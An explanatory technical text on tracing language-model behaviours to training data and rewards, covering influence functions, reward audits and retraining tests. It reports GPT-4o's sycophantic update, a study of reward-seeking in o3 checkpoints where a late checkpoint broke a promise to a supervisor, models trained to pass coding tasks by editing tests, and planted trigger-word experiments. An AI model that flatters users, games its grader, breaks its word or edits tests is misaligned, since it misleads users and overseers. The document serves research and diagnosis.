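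Retraining addresses much of the objection. If deleting 30,000 chosen pairs and retraining reduces a behaviour far more than deleting 30,000 random ones, the chosen pairs as a group must have helped cause it, even if they were chosen for a crude reason. Some pairs in the group may not have mattered, because, as the toy example suggests, a pair can score well just because its accepted response is longer.

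Deleting the 30,000 pairs also does not show that they were the whole cause, because more than a third of OLMo 2's harmful responses remained. The rest of the cause may lie in similar pairs further down the list, or in pairs that look nothing like the behaviour, as the repetitive XML looks nothing like a general ability to use context. To test this, researchers could delete the pairs that a gradient method ranks highly and the probe does not, then retrain again. If the behaviour falls more than it does after deleting the same number of random pairs, the probe missed part of the cause.

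## Tracing a behaviour to a reward signal

All the methods described so far search a fixed collection of examples. Reinforcement learning has no such collection, because the model trains on its own rollouts. If the model starts to flatter its users, its later rollouts will be full of flattery, but that flattery is as much an effect of the habit as a cause, so the investigator has to find out what earned high reward.

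*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each response affects training in two ways. It changes the model's parameters, and the changed model then generates different responses to learn from. Attribution methods built for a fixed dataset miss the second effect.

Suppose a model uses some turn of phrase in a share $p$ of its responses, and those responses score $\delta$ higher on average. If a single parameter $s$ sets the log-odds of the phrase, the slope of the expected score is

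$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \delta\,p\,(1-p)$$

Training pushes $s$ upwards in proportion to this slope. The push is zero if the phrase earns no extra reward or if the model never uses it. For the same $\delta$, the push is 25 times stronger when half the responses contain the phrase than when 1% do, so a habit can grow unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly.

Many current systems compare only responses to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training uses each response's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, however high the score is. Training therefore favours a trait when responses with it outscore responses to the same prompt without it.

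### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little concern until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company then looked for the cause, using a procedure that would also work for many other habits.

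OpenAI first looked for where the habit clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly. The clustering pointed to the Nerdy personality, but the instruction to be playful could have explained some of it.

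OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). If those 21 were independent, a reward unrelated to the creature words would reach that share by chance about once in 75 tries.

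A reward audit of this kind can show that training favoured responses that mentioned goblins, which is enough to explain why the mentions spread. Those responses were probably more playful in other ways too, so the audit cannot establish that the goblins themselves earned the higher score. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, training would still encourage other playful tics even if the word "goblin" were penalised.

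*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter audit, in which a language model rewrites each response to change the trait and the investigator compares the scores. Rewriting also changes other things that can affect the score, such as length or polish, and RATE corrects for this by rewriting twice. To test for goblins, the language model would remove the goblin from a response, then add one back to the rewritten version, and the investigator would compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both would have the side effects of rewriting, so most of those effects should cancel out.

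The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is plausible, because the same parameters produce responses in both conditions. But a second cause that acted on both, such as another reward, would also have produced parallel rises.

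The last step was to look for reused outputs. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, and the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Fine-tuning on those rollouts then makes the model more likely to produce the tic again. Someone who searched only the fine-tuning data could have correctly identified these examples as a cause but missed the reward that led to them.

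OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone, but that only confirms that the prompt had encouraged them. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

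The account does not include the most informative test, a training run with only the Nerdy reward removed. OpenAI's fixes changed the reward and the data together, so even if a successor model never mentioned goblins, that would not show how much each had contributed. The account also does not explain where the first mentions of goblins came from or why the reward scored them highly. The evidence that this reward amplified the habit is strong for Nerdy responses and weaker for other responses.

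### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a more serious fault and published much less evidence about the cause. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

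According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift.

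If that is right, the behaviour was partly caused by how the rewards were weighted. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering response and user ratings add two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the response scores −0.4 in total, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it scores 0.2. An investigator therefore has to audit the weighted total as well as each reward, because the rewards themselves haven't changed and separate audits would give the same results before and after the update.

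OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and published no audit to support it. Restoring the previous version made responses more balanced, which shows that the update caused the problem but not which part of it did. OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem because none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault in that reward.

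### Arguing from the scoring rule

People outside a company rarely see its rollouts or scores, but they can still work out which behaviour a scoring rule favours and check whether models show it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) does this for hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from guessing is then

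$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. To make guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, for example, a wrong answer has to cost three points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a pretrained model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has rarely or never seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A search for the training document that caused a wrong birthday could therefore find nothing, because the cause is the objective combined with a shortage of data.

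Benchmarks are not usually training rewards, but their scoring rules can still lead models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers choose data, architectures and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. The researchers tested a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, versions of the same safeguard raised the score at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero.

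Working out what a reward rule favours does not show that training would produce that behaviour, or that a different rule would have prevented it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both by training Llama 3.1 8B separately with each of two rewards. The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-way reward gave 0 for admitting uncertainty. The figures are averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered from memory.

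| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This comparison strongly supports the argument about guessing, and OpenAI did not publish one like it for the goblins. GRPO explains why abstention disappeared under the two-way reward. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every response gets the same score and the model learns nothing from that group. Abstaining affects training only when another response in the group is correct, and then it always scores below average.

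The scoring rule predicts the direction in which a behaviour changes better than it predicts where the behaviour ends up. *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed three-way reward can push a model into abstaining on everything, although in theory such a reward should teach it to answer when it is confident enough and abstain otherwise. Early in training, most of the groups of responses that affect abstention contain no correct answer, so abstaining scores best. Once every response in a group abstains, the scores no longer differ and learning stops.

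### What the model learned from the reward

Researchers can know the reward and still not know what the model learned from it. In one experiment, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

A language model rewarded for good code may learn to do what users want, or it may learn to produce whatever it expects the grader (the process that scores it) to reward. The second tendency is called reward-seeking, and during training the two usually look the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but the prompt also contained a stray note that a grader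 rewarded even ones.

A reward can also produce a habit that doesn't depend on the model's expectations about a grader. Mentioning goblins was probably such a habit, because the model also did it in ordinary chats where the Nerdy reward never applied.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test to separate reward-seeking from serving the user or developer. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented the grader's preference as fact. The documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI complying, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable because the model may recognise a test and respond to that.

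One planted fact is not enough to separate the explanations. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and the model starts using them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In the first, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the second, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which the feature appears,

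$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other party, and near zero if it follows neither.

To check the test, the researchers trained three models, each to please one known party. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly put the grader slightly ahead of users for the model trained to please users. The researchers blame that model's training rather than the test, which is reasonable because the original model already favoured the grader.

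They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The clearest result came from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needs that tool to finish. At the late checkpoint, the model broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

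The trend might arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The steadier gaps between other parties count against this explanation, but not decisively, because better absorption would magnify an existing preference for the grader and leave a lack of preference unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately and rejected it, but their evidence for the trend comes from a single training run. Finding no reward-seeking would also be hard to interpret, because the documents sometimes don't affect behaviour even when the model can recall them.

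A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The check compared the trained models with the original models, not with models trained on tests they could not edit, so the rise could come from reinforcement learning on code in general rather than from rewarding the cheating.

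### Tracing a behaviour to single rollouts

A developer who knows which reward was at fault may still want to find the rollouts through which it shaped the behaviour, for example to keep them out of the next fine-tuning set. Gradient methods can score rollouts much as they score documents. Hu and colleagues did this within single rounds of training, in which a model generates a batch of experience and then trains on it. In two simple navigation games, the most harmful records were often moves that the training algorithm had valued wrongly, such as a step away from the goal that it credited as good. Looking at the moves alone would not have revealed these errors.

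A sample's score for one round can differ from its effect on the whole run. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found moves in a spacecraft-landing game that seemed harmful within their own round but helped in the long run. Their method follows a sample's effect through later rounds, including its effect on what the model generates next. On two simulated robots, the scores had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the effect on later rollouts made almost no difference. However, that test covered only two consecutive rounds, whereas the goblins spread through rollouts that OpenAI reused in later training.

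The most careful test on language models so far is a planted-behaviour experiment by Nautiyal, an independent researcher, and its results are not very encouraging. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write "QZXBT" whenever the prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz". A short round of fine-tuning on ten examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it with a bonus for rollouts that contained "QZXBT". Only a random half of rollouts were eligible for the bonus, which stopped after the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

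Nautiyal confirmed that the bonus mattered by running a removal test on an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus continued throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect. The test used only 20 prompts, so the smallest drop amounts to three prompts.

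Gradient methods found the boosted rollouts with between four and five times the precision of chance, but only by identifying the training steps at which the model learned something. Among those steps, they did no better than chance. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and in two of the three runs it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. In GRPO, a group whose responses all score the same contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in score, so the steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients.

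Scoring each rollout separately had another problem. By that point, between 82% and 93% of the model's responses to the trigger contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual. Measuring how probable each response was under the model identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method did. Once Nautiyal corrected for this, the results varied between two batches of responses from the same checkpoint, as well as between training runs.

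In all three runs, Nautiyal found a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) between the gradient of the "QZXBT" token alone and a target built from real responses containing the word. When the target was built by putting the word at the start of a reply, the similarities were close to zero or negative. The signal is therefore present in the few tokens that carry the behaviour, but averaging over a whole response hides it. This fits the earlier finding that scoring single tokens worked much better than scoring documents for toxic language. However, a single made-up word is an easier case than flattery, which is usually spread across a whole response.

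Searching the rollouts for "QZXBT" and checking which had scored well would have revealed this planted cause without gradients, since it would have identified nearly all the boosted rollouts. OpenAI found its models' goblin references in much the same way. Gradient methods would be most useful for behaviours that have no telltale word, but this experiment did not test such behaviours.

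## Testing an attribution by changing the data and retraining

If the training examples ranked highest by an attribution method caused a behaviour, a model trained without them should show less of it. A retraining test checks this prediction by changing the data, training again and repeating the original measurement. This is the most direct evidence of a cause that researchers can get, but a poorly designed test can mislead as easily as an attribution score can.

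### Designing the test

Deleting the suspected examples and retraining shows how the model would behave without them. Swapping their labels, as Goodfire's researchers did with OLMo 2's preference pairs, tests whether correcting the examples would fix the behaviour. Adding the examples to a clean dataset tests whether they can produce the behaviour, but even if they can, the model under investigation may have acquired it another way.

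Adding data is also a good first check that a planted fault has changed the model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, trained models on false facts, made for example by replacing Microsoft with Google. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the planted answer to 44% of test questions, compared with 2% without the false facts. For the smaller Pythia-1B the figures were 9% and 2%, so there was much less planted behaviour for a tracing method to explain.

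Deleting data shrinks the dataset. Researchers can accept a shorter training run, repeat the remaining data, or fill the gap with other text. If they fill the gap, the test measures the combined effect of removing the original data and adding the new text.

The new run has to start from a checkpoint that predates the suspected data. For preference data, that is the model after fine-tuning. For pretraining text, it usually means training from scratch, so most such tests use small models. To compare ways of selecting pretraining data, Jiao and colleagues save compute by branching from a partly trained model and training for only 200 more steps, but the result then depends on the branching point. The MATES method tied for first place when the branch started at step 10,000 but finished half a point behind the best method when it started at step 30,000. Changing the random seed in this test changes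 the average by only about 0.1.

Deleting any training examples changes a model a little, so the right comparison is with models retrained without the same number of random examples. In Rosser and Lee's experiment on risky financial advice, deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the misalignment rate by only 1.7 points more than deleting as many at random. A stricter control is to delete other examples that match the highest-ranked ones on some simpler property, such as topic, length or the gradient size that explained most of Nautiyal's results.

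A test by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, is a good model for choosing the number of runs and handling side effects. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples and picked 50 facts that it had learned. They then used each attribution method to select up to 11,522 examples to delete, the same limit for every method. They retrained with eight seeds for each method's deletions, and did the same with nothing deleted.

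The models retrained with no data deleted got between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts right, averaging 86%. The original model had scored 100% because the researchers picked facts it got right. Using it as the baseline would have counted 14 points of ordinary variation as damage from the deletions. At the largest budget, the standard errors over eight runs were two to four points, so a single run would typically have been off by six to eleven points.

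Yu and colleagues also tested facts that shared a relation, such as place of birth, with the chosen 50, and facts that did not. Results for the second group changed by at most four points, so the deletions had not damaged the models in general. They did not compare these deletions with random ones, but even the largest removed less than 1% of the data.

### Unlearning as a substitute

Researchers sometimes avoid retraining by making the finished model forget the documents, a method called unlearning, as in the study of Olmo 3's social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues point out that forgotten knowledge can return when the model trains on independent facts, which suggests that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removed it. They also note that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge.

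They would therefore use unlearning only to screen candidates, which seems right, and test those that pass by retraining or by branching from an earlier checkpoint.

### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting the highest-ranked examples tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which grew out of the work on datamodels and TRAK, tests all the scores together. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, often half the data each, train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour $f$. If $\tau_i$ is the predicted effect of including example $i$, the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

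$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[f(\theta_{S_1}), \dots, f(\theta_{S_m})\big],\ \big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_1}\tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i\big]\Big)$$

It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

The earlier one-parameter model, trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a query target of 5, gives a small example. Its loss on the query was 0.5. The influence function predicts that removing the 10 adds 1.5 to this loss, and that removing the 1, 2 or 3 subtracts 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. These are the predictions and the results for every subset of two numbers:

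| Numbers kept | Value of $t$ after training | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 6.125 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.125 |
| 3, 10 | 6.5 | −0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2, 10 | 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 10 | 5.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

The predicted order is right for the three subsets without the 10 and backwards for the three with it, which gives an LDS of 0.77. With the 10 present, $t$ overshoots the target and the loss starts to rise again, which a straight-line estimate cannot predict. Three of the predicted losses are negative, which is impossible, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which depends only on the order.

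The LDS is only an approximate test, but Jiao and colleagues note that it still takes hundreds of retrainings, which rules out large models. Random halves of a dataset also rarely isolate a small cluster of harmful documents, so a method could have a good LDS and still miss the cluster an investigator wants to delete.

### Planted facts

Researchers can avoid most of this retraining by inventing the facts, as in *DataDignity*, and counting how many of the source documents a method finds. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), by Yu and colleagues, does this while varying one property of the dataset at a time. In the main task, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about 50 made-up functions that each always return the same made-up token. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among a method's top $N$.

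TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added one-line distractors, worded like the test question but about other functions. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. Keyword search with BM25 scored 1.00 without distractors and at least 0.89 with them. In a second task, about rules for sorting objects into two queues, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 and BM25 again scored 1.00.

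BM25 did well because each question shared a distinctive name or property word with the right documents. Much of the collapse in TRAK's recall came from compressing the gradients. With about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of the usual 4,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Every run had about the same number of training steps, so each document was repeated 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. The fall in recall therefore reflects fewer repetitions as well as more documents.

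### Why ordinary loss hides confident tokens

Part of the failure has a simple mathematical cause. For a correct token with probability $p$, the ordinary training loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-\nabla p / p$. The negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has the gradient $-\nabla p / \big(p(1-p)\big)$. So

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token that the model predicts with 50% confidence and 0.01 for one it predicts with 99% confidence. In a document that teaches what a function returns, the answer is the token the model has learned to predict confidently, so the ordinary loss gives it almost no weight. Tokens that the model still predicts poorly dominate the score, and most of them have nothing to do with the fact. Averaging over a document of about 250 tokens weakens the evidence further.

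Yu and colleagues made two corrections, using log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one run with distractors and 50 documents per function, a plain product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. On average across all tasks, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods. It could not improve standard TRAK, which does not score individual tokens. The sorting rules also remained difficult.

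The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence function because a finished model would learn little more from a token it already predicts. Without the factor, the scores no longer measure what the finished model would learn, but they may better reflect what the model learned from the token earlier in training. Only retraining can show whether the new scores better predict the effect of removal.

In the test on 50 real facts, they did. The table gives the results for the largest deletion, with scores summed over all tokens.

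| How the 11,522 examples were chosen | Share of the examples stating the facts that were among them | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on related facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC with log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |
| Product of gradients | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Product of gradients with log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8 |
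| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Every example that states one of the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |

Deleting every example that states the facts did much less damage than deleting EK-FAC's selection, which contained about a quarter of those examples. According to Yu and colleagues, the influential examples included many that teach the general pattern of answers for a relation. The falls on related facts fit this explanation and mean that some of the 44-point fall is damage to a shared skill. The model may also have known many of the facts from pretraining and needed fine-tuning only to learn how to give them as answers. A benchmark that counts supporting documents would have ranked BM25 far above the gradient methods, which is a good reason not to rely on one for claims about causes.

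### Deleting documents and suppressing tokens

The choice of unit mattered just as much in *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), a study of toxicity. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC scored highest largely failed to reduce toxicity, and deleting half the data raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%. The comparison model was trained on all the data, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from training on half as much.

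When the team replaced documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, the share of prompts that drew a toxic response from Pythia-160M fell from 56% to 30%. The same classifier graded the responses, which favours this method, but the result suggests that the problem was partly EK-FAC's ranking and not only the use of whole documents.

The team then changed the scoring. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, so that common words such as "the" would mostly cancel out. They scored tokens separately, gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included the token on either side of each one. This produced a set $T$ containing 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting these tokens, they trained the model against them:

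$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and the team set $\lambda$ to 1. The first term raises the probability of ordinary tokens, and the second lowers that of the chosen ones. The share of prompts that produced toxic responses fell from 56% to 5% in Pythia-160M, and from 59% to 6.5% in Pythia-1B. Subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell by a little more than half in the larger model. Perplexity rose by 4% in the smaller model and by 19% in the larger one. The larger model's increase was nearly as big as the one that deleting half the documents had caused in the smaller model.

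Coalson and colleagues found a repair that worked, but their result is weaker evidence about which tokens made the model toxic. As with swapped labels, the penalty could reduce toxicity even if the tokens had contributed little. Testing how much they contributed would require retraining on the same documents without the penalty and leaving the chosen tokens out of the loss.

### Whether the methods agree

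Different kinds of attribution method often rank training documents differently, so a retraining test that supports one method may not support another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from embeddings. The paper also tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for embeddings and shared words.

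Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on such pairs could explain why very different methods often perform similarly in practice. But they fit a separate weight for each query in their prediction, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked documents in exactly the reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. This could be why some pairs of gradient methods had high accuracy but almost no average correlation.

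The study involved no retraining, so it cannot show which method is right. It suggests that a keyword search is a poor first filter for a gradient method, because the search may discard the documents the gradient method would have ranked highest. Agreement between two gradient methods is also weak confirmation, because they share many approximations.

Jiao and colleagues compared methods by their usefulness and found that none was best overall. In their test with false facts, where the swapped names broke the overlap in wording, BM25's top 50 contained 31% of the relevant examples for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 63% for gradient similarity. CATT gave the opposite result because the questions kept its distinctive names.

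In another test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-similarity method detected them almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.99 out of 1. When the chats also included refusals of similar requests, its score fell to 0.59, while the WildGuard classifier's barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The methods that compare training examples with known unsafe ones often flagged the refusals as unsafe.

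As in Rosser and Lee's experiment, better detection did not guarantee a safer model. On one dataset, activation similarity scored 0.99 for detection and the gradient method LESS scored 0.50. Yet deleting the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest cut harmful responses from 41% to 23%, while deleting activation similarity's top 30 cut them only to 29%. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because a model trained with no unsafe examples gave harmful responses 32% of the time, and deleting some of the bad data should not work better than leaving all of it out. The figures are averages over five rounds of responses, so they do not capture variation between training runs.

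The detection scores above used reference responses from the unsafe datasets as queries. When the queries were Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, the gradient methods fell from near-perfect detection to roughly chance on one dataset. This is the most worrying result for real investigations, because someone investigating an unexplained fault often has only the model's own responses to work from.

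### What each claim needs

Matlin and colleagues separate five claims an attribution study might make, each of which needs its own evidence. The claims do not form a fixed sequence. A developer can show that a change to the data works without knowing why, and a successful change does not confirm the explanation that inspired it. In the toxicity study, for example, the chosen tokens also worked for other models trained on the same text, but this does not show that the method's definition of a toxic token would apply to a new corpus. Nor does it show that the method would outperform a classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to calculate the scores is included. The table combines their list with the controls described in this section.

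| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These examples contributed to the behaviour | Scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data, then deletion and retraining compared with an equal random deletion | Whether the same examples would matter in later training |
| A shared property of the examples explains their effect | Inspection of the examples, with tests of rival explanations such as wording, format or source | Whether the model really depended on that property |
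| The pattern predicts new cases | Predictions checked against results that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect, if the results were only more attribution scores |
| Changing this data improves the model | A comparison that changes only this data, over several runs, with side effects measured | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the change works for other models and datasets |
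| The data produced a particular mechanism inside the model | A separately tested account that links the data, the model's internal workings and the behaviour | Which data to use in future |

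## Behaviours whose causes are spread over many examples

Deleting suspected examples and retraining gives a clear answer when a small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour, but often no such set exists. Many examples may teach the same thing, so deleting any one of them changes nothing, or several examples may have an effect only in combination. In these cases, scores for single examples are misleading even when exact, so a better approximation to the influence function would not help.

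### Two documents, A and B

Suppose that a model either shows a behaviour (1) or does not (0), and that only documents A and B affect whether it does. Both might state the same fact, so the model can learn it from either one. Or A might name a company's founder and B might give the founder's birthplace, so the model needs both to say where the company's founder was born.

| | Either suffices | Both are needed |
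|---|---|---|
| Trained on A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on neither | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A, or of removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each document | ½ | ½ |

Suppose a model learns a behaviour from two documents, A and B, and each document's score is the fraction of the behaviour that disappears when that document alone is removed from the training data. If either document is enough to teach the behaviour, the model still learns it when one is removed, so each scores 0 even though removing both would end the behaviour. If both documents are needed, removing either one ends the behaviour, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the whole effect.

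Shapley values avoid such totals. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied them to training data in 2019. Imagine adding the documents to an empty training set one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the behaviour of a model trained on the set $S$, and $P$ is the set of documents that come before document $i$ in the order $\pi$, then for $n$ documents

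$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\Big]$$

If either document suffices, the first in the order gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each document comes first in half the orders, so its value is one half in both cases.

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, which makes them attractive for paying contributors. But with a thousand documents, each would get a thousandth of the effect whether any one of them was enough to produce the behaviour or the model needed them all. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, because deleting one document works only if the model needed them all.

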